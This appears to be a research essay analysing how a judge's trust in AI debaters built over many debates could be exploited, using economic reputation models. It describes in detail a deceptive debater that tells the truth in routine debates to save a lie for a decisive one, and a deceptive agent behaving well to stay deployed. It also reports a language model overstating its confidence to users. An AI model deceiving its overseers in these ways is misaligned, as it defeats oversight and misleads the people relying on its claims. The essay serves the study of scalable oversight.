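# Reputation and judge trust built up over many AI debates

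## How AI debate works and where a judge's memory enters

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model and cannot check everything they claim. The judge picks a winner, which receives a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is one of several methods for scalable oversight, which means giving an AI system accurate feedback on work that its supervisors could not do themselves and may not be able to assess unaided.

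Most research on debate looks at one debate at a time. A judge in regular use would see hundreds, and would probably come to trust some debaters more than others. This trust helps if those debaters really are more reliable. But a dishonest debater could exploit it by telling the truth in many debates with ordinary stakes (routine debates) so that the judge believes it in the rare one that matters far more (the decisive debate). No experiment appears to have tested this directly. The available evidence comes from economic theory, arguments about deceptive AI, and experiments with people and with language models.

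### The protocol

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner based on an instruction, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither debater benefits from going easy on its opponent.

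Irving and colleagues give a sample debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because dropping a line of argument counts as conceding. A debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and Irving and colleagues hope that two strong opponents will choose the path with the decisive arguments. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can use the result of one game to make a fair guess at which of two professionals is stronger, without understanding the moves.

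Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty should be the best strategy for both sides at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question, but they also show an idealised case in which it holds. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. If her total is false, her count for the lower or upper half must be false too, and Bob names the half that is wrong. Alice has to defend a count for that half, and Bob keeps dividing the range until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge can then test that number to find out who lied.

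A judge of the prime-counting debate doesn't need to trust anyone, because the judge can check the last step. But the vacation debate ends with a claim about passport processing times, and the judge probably has to take Bob's word for it.

### Training and use

The 2018 proposal mainly concerns training. Each verdict becomes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the debater's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the winning behavior more likely. After training, people ask the system a question and act on its answer. Irving and colleagues note that the system can then answer without a debate, since training should already have taught it to answer honestly.

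In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), one model acts as both a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The generator's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. The judge model stays frozen throughout training. This set-up reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors, compared with training without a critic.

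Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. In their scheme, the system keeps debating and learning from the verdicts after it is deployed. The argument aims to cap the share of wrong answers, and they say explicitly that it works only where a few errors do little harm, not where stakes are high. This restriction matters for judges with memories, because a debater that lies once in a thousand debates has an error rate of 0.1% even if it picks a high-stakes debate for the lie.

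A successful lie also does more harm in use, where somebody acts on it, than in training, where it produces one wrong reward among very many. So the decisive debate will usually happen in use, even if much of what the judge remembers comes from training or from earlier, more routine use.

### Two kinds of trust

Trust here means the probability a judge assigns to a debater's unchecked claim being true. A judge can come to trust Bob's claim about the two-week passport service in two different ways.

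The judge may reason that Alice wants to win and would have objected if Bob's claim were false. This is trust in the set-up, and it would apply equally to a stranger or a known liar in Bob's place. Alternatively, the judge may recall that Bob's earlier claims about travel documents turned out to be right. This is trust in a particular debater, and it depends on the judge's memory of that debater's earlier claims and whether they proved true.

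The theory of debate relies almost entirely on the set-up to keep debaters honest. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice describes the colour of a pixel and Bob does not use his own pixel to disprove it, the judge can take this as an admission that Alice is right. Kovařík and Carey (2019) go further in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical model in which debaters reveal facts to a judge who can verify one fact per debate. They leave out lies about those facts because an opponent could point to the lie and the judge could test and penalise it, so they reason that no sensible debater would tell one.

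Both arguments need an opponent who can tell that the claim is false and can show it within the limits of the debate. Opponents sometimes fail to do this. In the debates between people run for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases where the judge chose wrongly. Such gaps give a judge a reason to rely on the debaters' track records.

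The same experiment introduced consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers and has an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge may question the consultant but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and may reward whatever sounds true. Judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. Later results depend on who is judging, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates.

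Consultancy removes the main support for trust in the set-up, because nobody present has an interest in objecting. A judge can still weigh the arguments and ask awkward questions, but otherwise can only rely on the consultant's track record or take its claims on faith. Such credulity is not rare. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) described an AI judge, from another group's experiment, that sided with the lone consultant about 90% of the time.

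### How a record gets in

Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They allow that debaters might draw on past debates, but argue that this does not change the best strategy in a zero-sum game. Their argument is about debaters who remember past debates but face the same game each time. If the judge remembers too, the game can change from one debate to the next, because the verdict can depend on what happened in earlier ones.

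A human judge keeps a record of debaters without anyone having to design one, because people remember names and who misled them. In the 2023 experiment, 19 participants served as both debaters and judges over several months, and judges learned the right answer as soon as each debate ended. Judges could have used debaters' reputations, but the researchers did not let participants see who else was in a debate until they had filled in a feedback form afterwards. Even without this precaution, a judge's memories would have been poor evidence of honesty, because debaters did not choose which answers to defend. A debater's record is informative about honesty only where debaters decide for themselves what to claim, as they do in the 2018 proposal.

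A language model acting as judge normally has no memory of earlier debates, so any record of them has to be supplied as text, for instance as notes in its prompt. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), most AI judges that have any memory keep only a short buffer within one evaluation, and few carry experience from case to case. In the survey's examples, those few store collections of past failures and templates for types of error, not a history of who said what.

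Some systems already use agents' past records in a related technique called multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question, discuss it and pool their answers, often by a vote. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MiniRep*, in which every agent keeps a persistent identity and its past performance affects its weight on the next task. They also plan for an agent that behaves well until it has influence and then submits a wrong answer. *CortexDebate* (2025) computes a trust score for the links between debaters, with a reliability term taken from past debates. That term averages how confident a debater was in its own answers, so it measures accuracy only indirectly.

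The judge's own training is the least visible way for a debater's reputation to affect verdicts. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Buhl and colleagues likewise assume a simulated human judge. If the human verdicts favoured a certain debater, and the transcripts carried its name or a recognisable style, the judge model could learn that preference. An auditor would then have no stored record of the preference to read or correct. The frozen judge that Kenton and colleagues used cannot learn such a preference during the run, but it keeps whatever it learned before.

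All of these routes assume that a debater has a stable identity, which is less obvious for AI systems than for people. When one model plays both sides, every debate adds both a win and a loss to its record. Further training also changes the model, so the one now debating is not quite the one that earned the record.

### What fifty clean debates are worth

Under simple assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the weight a judge should put on a clean record. Suppose a debater is either honest and always tells the truth, or dishonest and tells the truth in a routine debate with probability q, independently each time. Before any debates, the judge assigns probability π to the debater being honest. After every debate, the judge finds out whether the debater's claim was true.

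An honest debater produces n clean debates in a row with certainty, and a dishonest one does so with probability qⁿ. The probability that a debater with a clean record is honest is therefore

π / (π + (1 − π)qⁿ).

Take π = 0.5 and q = 0.9, so that the dishonest type lies in one routine debate out of ten. Then q⁵⁰ is about 0.005, and fifty clean debates raise the probability of honesty from 50% to about 99.5%. The result is very sensitive to q:

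| Chance q that a dishonest debater tells the truth in a routine debate | After 10 clean debates | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 52.5% | 62.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Checking only some claims weakens the record as evidence of honesty, just as a higher q does. If the judge learns the truth about only one claim in five, chosen at random, a debater with q = 0.9 has a 98% chance of avoiding exposure in each debate, and fifty apparently clean debates raise the probability of honesty to only 73%. Good opponents can have a similar effect, because even a dishonest debater has reason to avoid routine lies that opponents reliably catch, which pushes q towards 1. The judge then has excellent reason to trust the set-up but has learned almost nothing about the debater.

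Practical reputation systems often drop the two types and count outcomes instead. Beta reputation, a 2002 method that Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline, estimates the chance of good behaviour from the numbers of good and bad outcomes so far. If the judge starts with no lean either way, fifty true claims and no false ones give a 51/52 chance, or about 98%, that the next claim is true. Like the calculation above, this estimate assumes that a debater's chance of telling the truth is fixed, so the judge can estimate it from routine debates and apply it to the decisive one.

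A strategic liar, who tells the truth only when it is advantageous, breaks the assumption. Such a debater can set q to 1 in every routine debate and lie only in the decisive one. The bottom row of the table then applies, and the judge learns nothing from any number of clean debates. A judge who had assumed that q was 0.9 would enter the decisive debate 99.5% confident in a claim that has an even chance of being false. But a liar who waits may pass up smaller lies that would have worked, and the decisive debate may never come. What q would a liar choose, and how much should a judge who knows that the liar is choosing it still believe?

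## The economics of a liar who waits for the decisive moment

A strategic liar chooses how often to tell the truth, so a judge has to work out which rate would benefit the liar most before drawing conclusions from a clean record. Economists have modelled problems like this since the early 1980s. Game theorists had trouble explaining why anyone would guard a reputation over a fixed number of encounters. In the last encounter, nobody has a reputation left to protect, so everyone does whatever benefits them immediately. Everyone can foresee this, which removes the reason to protect a reputation in the encounter before, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided this problem by adding a little uncertainty about what a player wants. If newcomers to a market can't rule out that the established firm likes fighting off competitors, even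 a firm that dislikes it has reason to fight early on.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied the idea to information. A receiver makes a series of decisions, some more important than others, and depends on a sender who knows more. The sender may be a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Either can claim to be a friend, so the receiver can learn about the sender's motives only from what the sender does. A sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend for a while. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, summarise the argument by saying that the partnership lasts until someone "cashes in".

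In AI debate terms, the sender is a debater and the receiver is the judge. The friend is the honest type and the enemy is the strategic liar. Sobel's setting has no opposing debater, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) gives a wartime example of this strategy. German counter-intelligence captured several radio transmitters of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in Western Europe, and kept them on the air. The Germans sent Moscow accurate and even important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the transmitters when a false message could do the most damage. Moscow knew that the Germans could locate transmitters, so it had reason to be suspicious throughout. The scheme did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, who was pretending to cooperate, got a warning out.

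### When it pays to cash in

Ettinger and Jehiel built a version of Sobel's game with simple payoffs. In each debate, the debater makes a claim that is either true or false, and the judge reports a probability d that the claim is false, so the judge's trust is 1 − d. The judge loses the debate's weight times d² if the claim was true, or times (1 − d)² if it was false, and the liar gains the same amount. Under this scoring rule, the judge does best in any single debate by reporting its real belief.

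A liar in a debate of weight w thus gets wd² for telling the truth and w(1 − d)² for lying. The difference is w(1 − 2d), which is the immediate gain from a lie. It is largest when the stakes are high and the judge is trusting. The cost of the lie is the liar's reputation, because the judge learns after each debate whether the claim was true and the honest type never lies. The liar should cash in when

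w(1 − 2d) > value of later debates with a clean record − value of later debates after exposure.

Once the liar is exposed, the judge and the debater both know that they want opposite things. If the liar lied more than half the time, the judge could gain by believing the reverse of each claim, and if it lied less often, by believing each claim. So the liar lies exactly half the time, the judge sets d at ½, and the judge loses ¼ of the debate's weight whether the claim is true or false. An exposed liar still gains something, because the judge has lost a source of information and has to guess.

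The value of a clean record is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the judge will trust that record later. That trust depends on how many other liars would also have kept their records clean.

### Two debates

Suppose there are two debates, a routine one of weight 1 and a decisive one of weight W, and that half of debaters are honest. The judge and the debater both know these numbers. Before the decisive debate starts, the judge finds out whether the routine claim was true.

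If every liar waited for the decisive debate, any one of them would do better by lying in the routine debate. Every routine claim would be true, so the judge would believe it completely and would learn nothing from a clean record. Half of the debaters entering the decisive debate would be about to lie, and the judge would set d at ½. A liar who waited would earn nothing in the routine debate and W/4 in the decisive one. If it lied in the routine debate instead, it would earn 1 there and still earn W/4 in the decisive debate, even as an exposed liar.

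Liars also cannot all lie right away, because the judge would then treat a clean record as proof of honesty. The judge would fully trust a single liar who waited until the decisive debate, and that liar would earn W instead of W/4.

At equilibrium, then, some liars lie early and others wait, in proportions that make the two plans pay equally well. Let p be the chance that a liar lies in the routine debate. Half of all debaters are liars, so the judge's doubt there is

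d₁ = p/2.

Among debaters with a clean record after the routine debate, the liars are those who waited. All of them lie in the decisive debate, as they have nothing left to save the lie for. The judge's doubt there is

d₂ = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

A liar who lies first earns (1 − d₁)² + W/4. One who waits earns d₁² + W(1 − d₂)². Setting these equal gives

1 − 2d₁ = W[(1 − d₂)² − ¼],

and putting in the two values of d turns this into an equation for p alone:

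1 − p = W[1/(2 − p)² − ¼].

When W is 5, p is about 0.37, so 63% of liars save the lie. As a check, lying first earns about 0.66 + 1.25 and waiting earns about 0.03 + 1.88, for a total of 1.91 each. The judge's trust falls from 82% in the routine debate to 61% in the decisive one, even though the debater has told the truth in between.

Trust in the debater's claim falls even though the probability that the debater is honest rises from 50% to 61% after a clean routine debate. Most liars tell the truth in the routine debate, so a claim there is more reliable than the debater making it, but every remaining liar lies in the decisive debate, so the claim is only 61% likely to be true. A judge who treated trust as something a debater accumulates would wrongly expect trust in the claim to rise. The fall also hurts the honest debater, because the judge gives its true claim in the decisive debate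 a 39% chance of being false.

| Weight W of the decisive debate | Liars who save the lie | Trust in the routine debate | Trust in the decisive debate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 66% | 76% |
| 5 | 63% | 82% | 61% |
| 10 | 75% | 88% | 57% |
| 100 | 96% | 98% | 51% |

When the two debates matter equally, a clean record raises trust. Once the decisive debate matters about 1.7 times as much as the routine one, trust instead falls from the routine debate to the decisive one. As this ratio, W, grows further, nearly all liars wait, and trust in the decisive debate approaches 50%, the judge's starting point. This limit is the case from the Bayes' rule calculation in which a dishonest debater always tells the truth in routine debates. Liars in this example get close to it but never quite reach it.

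Each liar who waits makes the judge more suspicious of clean records, which makes waiting less worthwhile for other liars. When there are few liars, this effect deters little. When W is 5 and more than about two thirds of debaters are honest, every liar waits. If nine in ten are honest, the judge believes the claim in the decisive debate with probability 90%, the same as for a debater with no record. A judge therefore learns the least from watching debaters when it has good reason to think that most of them are honest.

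This analysis applies even if no AI debater chooses its plan at random. If some liars are impatient and others are patient, p is the share who are impatient. With many copies of a single model, p could instead represent the judge's uncertainty about which kind of liar training has produced. The balancing argument is weaker in that case, because training might not settle on the proportion at which both plans do equally well.

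### More routine debates

The same reasoning extends to records longer than one routine debate, as Ettinger and Jehiel prove for their game. If a liar might tell its first lie in any of several debates, it must do equally well from each choice. The results below assume that W is 5, half of debaters are honest and every routine debate has weight 1.

| Routine debates before the decisive one | Liars who save the lie | Trust in the decisive debate after a clean record |
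|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 61% |
| 4 | 40% | 71% |
| 10 | 13% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |

Here a long record does separate honest debaters from liars, because a liar who waits gives up earnings. A liar who tells the truth to a fully trusting judge earns nothing, while an exposed liar earns ¼ in every debate. Over enough routine debates, those quarters add up to more than a lie saved for the decisive moment would bring.

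A rough formula follows from this. Let R be the combined weight of all the routine debates. A liar who is truthful throughout and then lies in the decisive debate, where the judge's trust is t, earns about Wt². A liar who gives itself away near the start earns about R/4 + W/4. The two are equal when

t = ½√(1 + R/W).

This approximation comes within a few percentage points of the exact answer when there are more than a handful of routine debates, unless honest debaters are so common that every liar waits for the decisive debate. Trust reaches 100% when the routine debates together weigh about three times as much as the decisive one.

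For the debater with fifty clean debates, the record proves honesty in this model if the decisive debate has a weight of 10. If the weight is 100, the judge's trust should be about 62%, and at 1,000 it should be about 51%. Trust should depend on how much a liar would have given up by telling the truth, relative to what it stands to gain. Fifty true statements on trivial matters have almost no combined weight, so Sobel's condition that information be valuable as well as accurate is important here.

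With four routine debates and W at 5, some liars lie in the first debate and some in the second, but none lie in the third or fourth. The judge's trust is 78% in the first debate, 90% in the second, 100% in the third and fourth, and 71% in the decisive one. The judge is right to trust completely in the last two routine debates but would be wrong to keep doing so in the decisive debate.

In Ettinger and Jehiel's main case, the key debate is the fifth of twenty and has a weight of 5, and only one debater in five is honest. Solving their equations for this case gives trust of 61%, 69%, 80% and 92% in the four routine debates before it and 65% in the key debate, with about 14% of liars waiting until then to lie. When Ettinger and Jehiel ran the game with people, more of the liars waited.

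### When the liar wants to keep its position

The reassuring result about long records depends on the liar losing something whenever it tells the truth. But in many situations a dishonest agent benefits from behaving well, because it keeps its job.

Salonen and Wiberg work through a game of this kind, closely based on Kreps and Wilson's. A board fills a post five times, each time choosing between a safe candidate worth 0.5 to it and an abler one with uncertain motives. The abler candidate is worth 1 if it follows the policy the board wants and 0 if it follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the abler candidate shares the board's aims, so it would choose the safe candidate if it filled the post only once. An abler candidate with other aims earns 3 per term for holding the post and doing as it likes, 2 for holding the post and following the board's policy,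 and 1 for doing as it likes without the post.

In this equilibrium, the board appoints the abler candidate for the first four terms. A candidate with other aims behaves perfectly for three terms, has an even chance of behaving well in the fourth, and does as it likes in the fifth. After three good terms, the board's estimate that the candidate shares its aims is still one in three, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved the same way. Only good conduct in the fourth term raises the estimate, to one half.

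The coin toss has the same explanation as the early lies in the debate example. If every such candidate behaved well in the fourth term, the board would learn nothing and would not reappoint anyone for the fifth, so good conduct in the fourth term would be wasted.

All five terms in this game matter equally, yet three of them reveal nothing about the candidate. A candidate that behaves gets 2 per term, against 1 for a candidate the board has found out and stopped appointing. Waiting therefore raises the candidate's payoff, whereas in the debate example each wait lowers the liar's payoff by ¼. An AI debater whose developer would retrain or withdraw it after a lie is probably closer to the candidate than to Ettinger and Jehiel's sender, at least if it has aims that depend on staying in use. A long record would then be weaker evidence than the table above suggests. The board still benefits,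 because it gets three terms of good service from someone who doesn't share its aims, and Salonen and Wiberg point out that it is better off not knowing the candidate's aims.

The size of the stakes need not be fixed in advance either. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) lets one party choose how important each decision will be. In its model the sender's motives are known and the receiver may be biased, so only the receiver might pretend. If the possible bias is large and the receiver's initial reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both starts with small decisions and moves on to larger ones. The biased receiver randomises between acting on its bias and acting as an unbiased receiver would, and its reputation improves at a particular speed. Honest communication would break down in the current period if the reputation improved faster, and in a later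 period if it improved more slowly. The greater the potential conflict, the smaller the first decisions are and the faster they grow.

Both sides in that model also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible. The debate example suggests that the judge would benefit from this too, since the problem there is that one debate outweighs everything before it.

### When no moment is marked as decisive

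The examples so far have a visible turning point, such as a debate that counts for more or a final term. In *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a deceiver who has no such turning point. They begin with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve. Agassi said that returning the serve was easier than holding back the knowledge for most of the match, so that the opponent would not notice, and saving it for a point that could decide the match.

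In their model, a spy may or may not be able to observe what a target does. The target knows each day's conditions and wants to act on them, but its actions would reveal those conditions to a spy who is listening. The target can mislead the spy by acting against its own information, but it then loses the benefit of acting on the day's conditions. The spy can make a bold move based on what it has seen, which reveals that it has access, or the neutral move that a spy without access would make. The game has no final day, and all days matter equally except that future ones are discounted.

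Both sides behave unpredictably at first. The target sometimes acts against its information, and a listening spy strikes only some of the time. Each quiet day makes the target less suspicious and more open, so the spy has more to gain from striking the next day. A few quiet days are weak evidence that nobody is listening, and they make the target more vulnerable if a spy is.

The waiting eventually ends. Once the target's suspicion is low enough, the target stops hiding anything, so a listening spy has no reason to wait any longer and is certain to strike. If that day also passes quietly, the target can conclude that there was never a spy. This agrees with the debate example, where a long run of routine debates exposes every liar if the decisive debate doesn't carry too much more weight than the routine ones. In both models, waiting has to end because the prize stops growing. An AI debater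 that expected its opportunities to keep improving, for instance because people kept giving it more important questions, would not face that limit.

### What the example leaves out

The most obvious omission from Ettinger and Jehiel's model is an opponent, which could attack the liar's saved lie before the verdict. An opponent also changes what the liar is rewarded for. Ettinger and Jehiel's sender gains whatever the judge loses, so it has a reason to mislead even in trivial debates. A debater is rewarded for winning and may be able to win routine debates with the truth. It would then give up little or nothing by waiting, so saving the lie would be worthwhile for far more liars.

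The example also assumes that the judge discovers every lie as soon as the debate ends. Bils and colleagues make a similar assumption about the spy's bold moves and acknowledge that it often fails, citing the breaking of the German Enigma code. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose own information is unreliable. A liar can then pass off a lie as an honest mistake and deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

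In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the fifteen debates after the key one have no effect on when liars first lie, because the key debate carries by far the most weight and an exposed liar still earns its quarter in each of the others. If exposure ended the debater's career, or if another decisive debate lay ahead, the liar would have more to lose by lying in the key debate.

Finally, the judge and the liar both know the value of W and know in advance which debate is decisive. A liar that couldn't recognise the decisive debate might lie too soon or miss its chance. A judge that couldn't recognise it would be worse off, because it would trust the decisive claim as much as a routine one. When W is 5, it would place 82% trust in a claim that deserves 61%.

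## When a reputation keeps a speaker honest and when it fails

The liar in Ettinger and Jehiel's game gains whatever the judge loses, so a reputation is useful to it only for getting a later lie believed. Many speakers benefit from being believed even when everything they say is true. Doctors and stockbrokers, for example, earn more when clients believe their advice. An AI debater that wins routine debates with true claims would benefit from trust in the same way. Economists have worked out when this benefit is enough to keep an unscrupulous speaker honest, and have found several ways it can fail to do so.

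### Imitating an honest speaker

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the best-known favourable result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened earlier. The long-lived player would like to bind itself publicly to a fixed way of acting, which would earn it its "commitment payoff", but it has no means of doing so. If the opponents believe there is even a small chance that they are facing someone who always acts that way, a patient enough player still earns nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, because it can always imitate such a player.

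The proof counts how many times the judge can decline to rely on a truthful debater. Suppose a judge relies on a debater's claim only if it is at least 90% likely to be true, and initially gives the debater a 1% chance of being the honest type. Whenever the judge declines to rely on a claim, it must think the claim is less than 90% likely to be true. The honest type always tells the truth, so if the claim proves true, the probability that the debater is the honest type rises by a factor of more than 1/0.9. Starting from 1%, it can rise by that factor at most 43 times without passing 100%. So if a debater always tells the truth, the judge will decline to rely on it in at most 43 debates, however many there are.

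How much the debater loses over those 43 debates depends on its patience, which economists measure with a discount factor δ. A payoff in the next debate is worth δ times the same payoff now. If a debate is worth 1 with the judge's trust and 0 without it, the debater gets at least 65% of the commitment payoff when δ = 0.99 and at least 96% when δ = 0.999. The judge may come to expect that even a strategic liar will keep telling the truth, without ever becoming convinced that the debater is the honest type.

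This result protects the speaker more than the listener. The long-lived player can earn its commitment payoff by behaving well, but another strategy may give it a higher payoff. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, points out that Levine and Fudenberg's model also has equilibria in which the long-lived player rarely behaves well and its opponents receive their lowest possible payoffs.

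The result is also uninformative when honesty is worth nothing to the speaker. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the commitment payoff from honesty is zero, and even an exposed liar earns more.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

The committed type in Levine and Fudenberg's model always takes the same action. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, replace it with an honest type that chooses what to announce and then does what it announced. An opportunistic type has the same payoffs but can break its word. They mention the investment bank First Boston, whose head promised high bonuses in the early 1990s but did not pay them. Many key staff then left for a rival.

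The main example is a firm that meets a new customer in each period. The firm privately learns whether high effort is cheap or expensive this time, announces how much effort it will make, and then acts. The customer hears the announcement, knows whether the firm kept its word in the past, and decides whether to trust it. Each cell below gives the firm's payoff, then the customer's.

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
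|---|---|---|
| Effort is cheap, firm makes high effort | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Effort is cheap, firm makes low effort | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Effort is expensive, firm makes high effort | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Effort is expensive, firm makes low effort | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose effort is cheap 80% of the time. The firm prefers to have customers' trust when effort is cheap, earning 1, and to go without it when effort is expensive, earning 0. It would average 0.8. A firm that couldn't make announcements might have to make high effort every time to keep its reputation. It would then take a loss whenever effort was expensive and average 0.6. A reputation for honesty is more valuable than one for hard work because it lets the firm adapt to changes in the cost of effort.

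The firm may not get the 0.8 if it is always free to choose either level of effort, because there is then an equilibrium in which honest firms and opportunists both earn zero forever. In this equilibrium, customers believe that any firm announcing high effort is an opportunist about to cheat them. An honest firm therefore gains nothing by announcing high effort, so it announces low effort and delivers it. Opportunists do the same. Since no firm ever announces high effort, customers never get to test their belief.

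The trap disappears if the firm sometimes has no choice of effort. Suppose that in each period there is a 1% chance that only high effort is possible and a 1% chance that only low effort is. Honest firms must then sometimes announce high effort, so the announcement alone can't convince customers that they are facing a cheat. When the firm keeps its word to a sceptical customer, its reputation improves, and the counting argument applies again. A patient firm of either type now earns at least 0.778 in every equilibrium.

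A debater mostly reports facts and makes few promises. Fudenberg and colleagues model this case as a firm that chooses its effort, sees the resulting product quality, and then describes that quality to the customer. A patient firm can again secure its commitment payoff, provided every level of quality is possible at every level of effort. A debater may well meet this condition, since it doesn't control the facts, and an honest one will sometimes have to make the claim that a judge finds suspicious. For the result to hold, the judge needs a record only of whether each past claim was true, not of what it was about.

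In the model, the stakes can vary from period to period as long as they have a ceiling, but how patient the speaker must be depends on that ceiling. A debater patient enough to protect its reputation in ordinary debates may not be patient enough once a far larger prize is possible.

### When every speaker would gain by lying

Both models so far assume that some speakers are reliably good. In Pei's (2020) *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, every speaker would lie to a trusting listener, and speakers differ only in how much lying bothers them. In each period, a sender recommends a product to a new customer who knows how earlier recommendations turned out. The sender gains 1 from each sale and loses c, a lying cost that only the sender knows, whenever its recommendation is false. Because c is always below 1, the sender always gains from a lie that produces a sale.

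Suppose 30% of products are good, so a customer without advice would never buy. A sender that always tells the truth earns 0.3 on average. If customers knew that a sender had no scruples, it could earn no more than that in any equilibrium. But if they think each lie might lower its payoff by as much as 0.8, its best possible average is about 0.56 under Pei's formula. Customers then buy about 56% of the time, but only 30% of products are good, so at least 26 customers in every hundred buy a bad one. The sender reaches this average by lying, telling the truth until its reputation recovers, and lying again.

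Having more scrupulous speakers in the population gives liars better cover, up to a point. Pei finds an exception once some senders are ethical, meaning that their cost of lying is above 1. If customers believe that some sender might have an extremely high cost of lying, less extreme ethical senders can do well by copying that sender, which limits how often they lie. An unscrupulous sender hiding among them then has fewer chances to lie without standing out.

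*Trust and betrayals* (Pei 2021) finds the same cycle of using up and rebuilding a reputation in sales where the seller can shirk after the buyer trusts it. Suppose buyers trust a seller only if high effort is at least 50% likely, and a trusted seller earns 1 by shirking. High effort earns one kind of seller 0.8 and another kind 0.4. If buyers knew they were dealing with the second kind, it could average no more than 0.4. If they think it might be the first kind, it can average up to 0.62. This is still below its commitment payoff of 0.7, because the first kind also needs an incentive to make an effort, and providing that incentive uses up some of the gains.

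### Lies that pass for mistakes

A dishonest speaker in these models has a strong incentive to imitate an honest one, partly because the listener eventually learns what the speaker did. The insiders and financial gurus in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* run less risk because they can pass off lies as honest mistakes.

Suppose an honest debater is right 90% of the time, and the judge is 90% sure that a particular debater is honest. A dishonest debater has equally good information but states the opposite of what it believes in one debate out of five. If one of the debater's claims proves false, a judge using Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the debater is honest from 90% to 78%. Five true claims would then bring it back to 90%. If honest debaters never made mistakes, a single false claim would lower the probability to zero.

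The liar's record still gets worse on average, but slowly. With these numbers, the probability of honesty would typically fall to 50% only after about twenty debates, four of them containing lies. A liar with one important lie to tell could tell it well before then. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, markets may need to restrict trading by insiders, which removes the motive for lying instead of relying on reputation to control it.

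*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task. A user decides whether to pay the agent or do the task herself, without knowing how able the agent is or whether it is honest or cares only about fees. In the paper's two-period game, honest reporting by all agents is never an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report, so a dishonest agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation.

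The user in this game also doesn't learn how the agent would have performed on tasks she does herself. An agent that expects to fail can therefore avoid creating evidence by reporting low confidence, so that she does the task instead. Similarly, a judge who disregards a debater's claim and never checks it has no record of whether the claim was true.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour destroys 68% of what the user and agent could have gained from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which no user could recover by being more sceptical.

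Unreliable detection distorts a record even when speakers make no honest mistakes. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model an online seller with a public honesty score. When an item is of low quality, the seller can admit it, which always improves the score, or lie, which lowers the score only if somebody detects the lie. If the seller lies about a share u of these items and each lie has a chance γ of detection, the score settles at

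(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu).

With γ = 0.3, a seller that lies about half of its low-quality items has a score of 77%. Buyers who know γ can calculate from the score how often the seller really lies. The seller then gains nothing by managing its reputation, and its best policy is either to tell the truth every time or to lie every time. But if buyers take the score at face value, the seller can earn 41% more in the model's standard case.

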